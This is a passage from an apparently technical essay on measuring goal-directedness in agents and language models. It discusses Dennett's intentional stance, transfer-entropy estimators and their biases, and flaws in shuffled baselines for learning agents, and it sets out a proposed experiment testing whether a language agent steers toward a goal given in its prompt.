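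In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which nobody can touch but physicists find indispensable. He contrasts centres of gravity with "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. Both points are equally well defined, but Dennett suggests that centres of gravity deserve to count as real because they are good abstractions. On this view, goals can be real even though someone can always make up a utility function to fit a twitching creature. Such a function is like the lost sock centre because it doesn't help anyone predict the next twitch.

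*Grokking the Intentional Stance* argues more cautiously that there is no observer-independent fact about whether something is an agent, but there is an objective fact about how well the intentional stance models it for a given observer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives a similar reply in defense of measures such as MacDermott and colleagues', which make the interpretation explicit and give a score relative to a particular candidate goal.

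That seems right but incomplete. A speed camera can measure a car's speed even though speed depends on a frame of reference, but everyone agrees to measure it relative to the road. There is no such agreement about which goal to measure behaviour against. In CliffWorld, the same behaviour scored 18.9 for the reward the agent had been given and 35.4 for a narrower goal that nobody had given it. Both scores are objective in Dennett's sense, but they don't determine which goal the agent "really" had.

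Rajcic and Søgaard are closer to the other side than their paper's title suggests. They accept that the measures can be useful heuristics if researchers are open about their assumptions, and Dennett never claimed that goals were more than patterns worth describing. The dispute also matters less when someone gave the system its goal in advance as an instruction, because the instruction can serve as the standard of success.

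### A display that repairs itself

Suppose an engineer adds a circuit to the thermostat's screen that anticipates electrical faults and reverses their effects. If it is right 90% of the time, its rule is

next S = G⊕(estimate of D)⊕D,

which is exactly the servo's. The screen still does nothing but show the setting, and yet it would be arbitrary to say that the servo pursues its goal and the screen only reflects it. The repaired screen steers its digits toward the setting. It doesn't steer the room's temperature, which it has no way of affecting. Whether a system pursues a goal or reflects it can therefore have different answers for different states.

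The measures that allow a choice of target support this. If the target is the digits, scrambling the circuit's estimates lowers the screen's success rate from 90% to 75.6%, and the screen's goal-directedness with a fair-coin disturbance is 1 bit. An ordinary display would score 0 on both measures, as does this screen if the target is the room's temperature. Kenton and colleagues' test still excludes the screen, because if someone reversed the circuit's output, the circuit would keep adjusting the digits in the wrong direction.

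In a passage from Lancaster University's *Instrumentalism 2*, Dennett describes patterns in human behaviour that persist by "absorbing physical perturbations". The repaired screen fits this description on a small scale, because its digits stay correct despite electrical faults. Many computers have memory that detects and corrects flipped bits in the same way, but few people would say that the memory wants anything.

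*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes that attributing a goal to a system should unify behaviour that no single physical mechanism covers, which would explain their reluctance. An animal seeks food in many different ways, prompted by different things it senses, and saying that it wants food brings together behaviour that would otherwise seem unrelated. A self-correcting memory has only one mechanism, so an engineer who understands the circuit can predict everything it does without mentioning a goal.

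## Estimating goal influence in learning agents and language models

The six test systems follow rules with exact probabilities, but an analyst studying a trained agent usually has only a record of what happened and must estimate the measures from it. Tsur and colleagues survey the available methods and report that estimators with fewer assumptions about the signals generally need more data and have weaker guarantees.

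### Counting, neighbours and neural networks

The simplest method, a plug-in estimator, counts how often each combination of past and present values occurs, treats the frequencies as probabilities and puts them into the formula. An analyst with one long record cuts it into overlapping stretches and assumes that the same probabilities hold throughout (stationarity). The error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for a record of n steps, and no estimator can guarantee a faster rate.

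Estimates from counts tend to show influence where there is none. The estimate can't be negative, so chance coincidences in unrelated signals can only push it above zero. Tsur and colleagues report that, for unrelated signals, 2n times the estimate (in nats) follows a chi-squared distribution, whose average equals its degrees of freedom. Two binary signals with k steps of history have 2^k(2^(k+1) − 1) degrees of freedom. After 1,000 steps, unrelated signals would therefore appear to share, on average, about 0.004 bits per step with one step of history and about 0.087 bits with three. A device that copied its goal perfectly scored 0.081 bits when the goal flipped in 1% of steps, which is less than the three-step figure for unrelated signals.

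Using less history reduces this error but can attribute to the goal information that comes from the state's own older values. This can happen even if the goal and state together have a short memory, so the result is only an upper bound. Context-tree weighting avoids choosing a single length by averaging predictions from histories of many lengths, up to a maximum. However, the number of possible histories grows quickly with length, and two binary signals have about a million joint histories of ten steps.

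Continuous signals, such as temperatures, almost never repeat exactly, so an analyst can count repeated values only after sorting them into bins. Nearest-neighbour estimators use distances instead. For each moment, they find the few other moments that most resemble it across all the signals. They then count how many moments are at least as close when compared on only some of the signals, and calculate the information from those counts.

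Neural estimators replace the counts with trained networks. In the version Tsur and colleagues describe, two networks learn to distinguish the real next state from random substitutes. One receives only the state's past, while the other also receives the goal signal, and the estimate is the difference between their scores. The method can handle complicated signals, but its guarantee applies only as the record grows without limit. If the network without the goal signal trains badly, the goal will seem more informative than it is.

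Text causes a further problem for counting, because different sentences can describe the same state. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) give the example of "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2", which a counting method treats as two states. Their estimator, EELMA, converts text into lists of numbers that are similar for similar meanings. It then estimates how much an agent's action reveals about a later state, given the current state. The estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values in small text games where those values could be calculated.

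EELMA does not use the agent's goal, which Song and colleagues see as an advantage because nobody has to write tasks or label successes. They found that its estimates rose and fell with average task performance. But an agent with a large effect on the wrong things could also score highly, as with the board of useless switches.

### Infinite information

Simulated environments often have no noise, and transfer entropy can then be infinite. Suppose a simulated thermostat moves the room temperature a fixed fraction of the way toward its setting at each step, while someone turns the dial smoothly and unpredictably. The current temperature alone leaves a continuous range of possibilities for the next one. Adding the setting determines the next temperature to infinitely many decimal places, so the transfer entropy is infinite whether the thermostat closes 1% of the gap per step or all of it.

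*The problem of infinite information flow* (Bian and Bollt, 2025) proves that, under mild conditions, transfer entropy in a deterministic system with continuous values is either zero or infinite. Estimates from real data are always finite, but their size depends partly on the length of the record or the width of the bins.

Adding a little noise to the system makes the true value finite, but not necessarily useful. Bian and Bollt studied rules that multiply a number between 0 and 1 by a whole number d and keep only the fractional part. A larger d scrambles the input more, so less information should get through. But with noise added, the information depended only on the amount of noise, not on d.

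One proposal is to sort the values into bins. With 300 equal bins and evenly spread inputs, the information is log₂ 300 − log₂ d, which is 7.23 bits for d = 2 and 4.91 bits for d = 10. This ranks the rules correctly, but doubling the number of bins would add 1 bit to both results, so an analyst comparing agents must use the same bins for each.

### When shuffling gives a misleading baseline

Transfer entropy estimates are rarely exactly zero, so analysts usually compare them with a baseline. They shuffle the source signal many times, which should destroy any influence it had on the target, and recalculate the transfer entropy each time. If the original value exceeds at least 95% of the shuffled ones, they count it as significant. The test should then give a false alarm for about 5% of unrelated pairs of signals.

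Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran the test on agents that could not have influenced each other. They trained simple learning agents for 12,000 rounds in two games, a social dilemma about contributing to a public good and a coordination race, then paired agents from separate runs. Across 2,000 pairs per game, the test falsely detected influence in 100% of pairs from the social dilemma and 99.95% from the race.

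The cause was the training schedule. Like many learning agents, these began by acting mostly at random and explored less as training went on. In the social dilemma, cooperation was common early and rare later. If one agent cooperates in a given round, training is probably at an early stage, so an agent in a separate run will probably also cooperate around that round. Shuffling spreads the first agent's early moves over the whole run, which removes this correlation from the baseline and makes the original record look unusually predictable by comparison.

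Several obvious fixes failed. Shifting one record in time, instead of shuffling it, still gave false alarms for 100% and 98.2% of pairs. Giving each agent its own exploration schedule didn't help, because the problem requires only that both agents' behaviour changes over time. Even when the agents explored at a constant low rate, learning changed their behaviour enough to produce a false alarm rate of 23.5%. Ignoring small values didn't work either, because a cutoff high enough to remove every false alarm would also have removed 21.7% of the real links in a comparison set.

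Papadopoulos and Psannis tested three better remedies. One was to discard the first 8,000 rounds, by which time exploration had reached its minimum. Another was to condition the transfer entropy on the stage of training, in addition to changing the shuffle. The simplest was to divide the run into 32 blocks and shuffle only within each block, so that early moves stayed early. The false alarm rates were:

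| Remedy | Social dilemma, one learner per run | Social dilemma, four learners | Race, four learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard early rounds | 3.05% | 8.20% | 11.80% |
| Condition on stage of training | 5.05% | 20.25% | 8.55% |
| Shuffle within blocks | 5.25% | 9.80% | 5.50% |

They recommend shuffling within blocks, although it failed when four agents learned together in the social dilemma. When they added weak artificial links to the social dilemma records, shuffling within blocks detected 82.5% of the links, compared with 58.0% for conditioning. But it can miss influence that works slowly, because the shuffled records keep slow trends. In another experiment where the influence was slow, it detected 43% of links, while discarding early rounds detected 57.5%.

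The same error could easily affect a study of goals. Trainers often give an agent harder goals as it improves, so the goals and the agent's behaviour both change over time, even if the agent ignores the goals. If the goals are instead drawn at random from a fixed distribution, every order of them is equally likely, and shuffling them gives a fair baseline however much the agent changes. Shuffling can't help with a constant goal, because every shuffled record is identical to the original.

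### A flock with a known influence

A baseline can help show that influence exists, but the number of bits doesn't reliably measure its strength. Pang and Wang (2025), in *Quantifying Influence and Information Transfer in a Modified Vicsek Model with Non-reciprocal Interactions*, compared transfer entropy with influence in a simulated flock. At each step, every bird turns toward its neighbours' headings and then changes direction slightly at random. They defined one bird's influence on another as the size of the turn it causes, which they could calculate from the model's equations.

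With two birds and fixed noise, transfer entropy rose roughly in line with influence. This relationship did not hold when the noise changed. When the birds give each other's headings the same weight as their own, the influencer turns the follower by an average of 6° if the noise spans 36°, 30° if it spans 180°, and 45° if it spans the full circle. With more noise, the birds' headings differ more, so the follower has more to correct. Transfer entropy instead rises and then falls, reaching zero when the noise spans the full circle because the follower's next heading is then completely random.

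Pang and Wang also added noise to one bird at a time. Noise in the influencer mostly raised transfer entropy, because its heading varied more and gave the follower more to respond to, while noise in the follower mostly lowered it, because random changes hid the response. Transfer entropy can therefore rank two agents by how strongly they respond to their goals only if the goals vary equally and the noise is similar.

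A follower that turned away from the influencer also had positive transfer entropy. At low noise, its transfer entropy was higher than that of a follower that turned toward the influencer with the same weight.

These comparisons depend on Pang and Wang's definition of influence, which measures how much a bird turns, not how reliably it ends up facing the right way. The definition suits a thermostat reasonably well, since one in a draughty house has to make larger corrections. Pang and Wang also sorted headings into eight 45° bins, so many small turns would have left the recorded heading unchanged.

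### Hiding words from a predictor

Language has far too many possible sentences for counting, but a language model can supply the probabilities. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, use this to define semantic transfer entropy. To measure how much one speaker contributes to another's reply, they calculate

log₂ p(reply | conversation) − log₂ p(reply | conversation without the first speaker's recent words).

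They average this over replies and divide by length to get bits per token (a token is a word or part of a word). They block the model from using the first speaker's words directly when it predicts the reply, rather than deleting those words, and leave the rest of the conversation in place.

In 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity, the persuader's words improved predictions of the other person's replies by 1.70 bits per token. The other person's words improved predictions of the persuader's by 0.05 bits. In recorded counselling sessions that experts rated as low quality, therapists' words improved predictions of their clients' words by 1.62 bits per token, compared with 0.76 bits in high-quality sessions. Goodall and colleagues had expected this difference, because good practice in that style of counselling is to follow the client's lead.

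The figures depend on the language model. For one set of artificial conversations, three models gave averages of 0.513, 0.394 and 0.443 bits for the same direction of influence. The main differences between groups of speakers appeared with all three models.

The person who replied had already read the persuader's words, so hiding those words from the model does not intervene on that person or change the reply. Like ordinary transfer entropy, the measure can be positive without any influence, for example if both speakers are reading aloud from the same article. Goodall and colleagues acknowledge that a causal interpretation would require, among other things, that no hidden factor drives both speakers and that the conversation is stationary. To measure the persuader's influence, an experimenter would have to change what the persuader said and collect new replies.

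Estimating a goal's influence is much easier if the speaker is a language model. An experimenter can change the goal in its prompt, keep everything else the same and run it again. The change then affects the agent itself, not just an observer's prediction of it.

### Whether a stated goal drives action

In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, Jia (2026) ran experiments of this kind. Each prompt described an event and gave the model a few pieces of information, such as reasons, memories and constraints, one of which determined the correct action. The model chose from six responses, including two options, a veto and a decision to wait. Jia fixed the correct answer before the model responded and kept the scoring label out of the prompt.

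In the strictest test, removing the decisive information reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model, from 99.8% to 3.7%. A milder removal lowered accuracy by an average of 4.1 percentage points across four models. The difference suggests that the milder removal left enough information elsewhere in the prompt to preserve most of the models' accuracy. Similarly, cutting one of three redundant wires has no effect on a controller that follows the majority.

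Jia also replaced the decisive information with information from a different event. GPT-5.4-mini followed the wrong information in 95.8% of trials and Qwen3-max in 53.3%. This is good evidence that the information influenced the action, because a model that ignored it would be unlikely to switch to the other event's answer.

However, these tests can't distinguish steering from copying. In the experiment with replaced information, the decisive text contained the code for the correct action, as Jia acknowledges, so a model could succeed by repeating it. The model also responded only once and had no disturbance to correct, so a display that only shows its input would pass a test like this.

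Jia found some evidence that the results matter outside these artificial choices. In 300 real software problems, a score based on the same idea helped predict whether models would find the file that needed changing, raising the prediction's accuracy from 0.873 to 0.935, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But finding a file is still a single answer and doesn't require steering toward a goal over time.

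### Whether a represented goal drives action

An agent may also represent a goal internally. Arghal and colleagues' probes recovered an approximate goal location from a model's internal activity, but the model might not have used that information. One way to test this is to change the internal activity and see whether the model's behaviour changes too.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied when such changes work. They pushed the activity of four language models along directions associated with 50 concepts and measured the effect on the probability of related words. For a small push, the effect is approximately

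σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv).

Here v is the push, and Jv is the resulting change in the model's scores for all possible next tokens. The list r has a 1 for each token related to the concept and a 0 for every other token. The standard deviations (σ) and the correlation give more weight to tokens that were already likely.

Of the three factors, capacity, σ(Jv), measures how much the push affects the output at all. Responsiveness, σ(r), measures how easily the concept's probability can change in this context, and a probability already close to 0 or 1 is hard to change. Alignment, the correlation, measures whether the push favours words related to the concept. Shafran and Geva found that low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that pushing toward a concept made its related words less likely.

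These results suggest that a probe may find a direction that reveals the goal but has little effect on behaviour. When Shafran and Geva restricted their probes to directions with high capacity, they influenced the output much more effectively, while accuracy in detecting concepts fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. A push that has no effect in one situation also doesn't prove that the agent ignores the goal. If a wall leaves only one possible move, for instance, changing the represented goal can't change the move.

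Even a successful push shows only that the representation affects action, so a test for steering still needs disturbances.

### An experiment on one agent

Suppose the agent is a language model working in a simulated building with four rooms and one crate. Its task is to keep the crate in a room named in its prompt until the episode ends after 40 steps. The crate is always in exactly one room, and the agent can see which one.

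Before starting, the experimenter stops training the model and writes down the four possible goals and the test for success. This keeps the experimenter from later revising the goal to match where the crate ends up.

The experimenter then fixes the layout of each episode, including the crate's starting position, and uses a random number generator to choose the room named in the prompt. The choice must affect the building only through the prompt. This rules out a common cause of the prompt and the outcome. Otherwise, the program that sets up the tasks might often place the crate near the room it was about to name, and an agent that ignored the prompt and always used the nearest room would seem to follow instructions.

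In a randomly chosen half of the episodes, the experimenter moves the crate at the midpoint to a room chosen at random from all four. This rules out success by copying the prompt into a fixed plan. An agent that followed such a plan without checking the result would do well in the undisturbed episodes, but after a disturbance it would have the crate in the right room only a quarter of the time. The prompt says "keep" because an agent asked to "deliver" the crate could reasonably stop once it had done so.

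The experimenter should also check that the agent is responsible for any correction. The building's software might include a tidying routine that reads the prompt and returns the crate without the agent's help. To test for this, the experimenter repeats the disturbed episodes but replaces the agent's actions with those from an undisturbed episode with the same layout and goal. If the crate still returns to the right room, something other than the agent is returning it.

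In an ideal case without mistakes, the success rates would be:

| System | Undisturbed | Disturbed | Disturbed, actions replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that steers | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Agent with a fixed plan | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| Agent that ignores the prompt | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Agent that always chooses a wrong room | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Building that returns the crate itself | 100% | 100% | 100% |

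The experimenter records the goal, the disturbance, every action and every position of the crate, with the time of each. If the agent steers, its actions after a disturbance should depend on both the goal and where the crate went. Estimating the information in the whole record by counting would be impractical, because four rooms and 40 steps allow about 10²⁴ sequences of positions. Success is easier to count because each episode gives a single yes-or-no result.

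An agent that ignored its goal would succeed in about 25% of 200 disturbed episodes, give or take 3 percentage points. The experimenter can check this baseline by shuffling the goals among the episodes and counting successes again, which is valid because the goals were originally assigned at random. If the agent succeeded in 90% of episodes, the satisfaction floor would be 1.37 of the 2 bits in the choice of room.

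If success drops to 25% only after disturbances, the experimenter should check a few episodes by hand before concluding that the agent doesn't steer. The agent may have noticed that the crate was missing and searched for it, but run out of steps.
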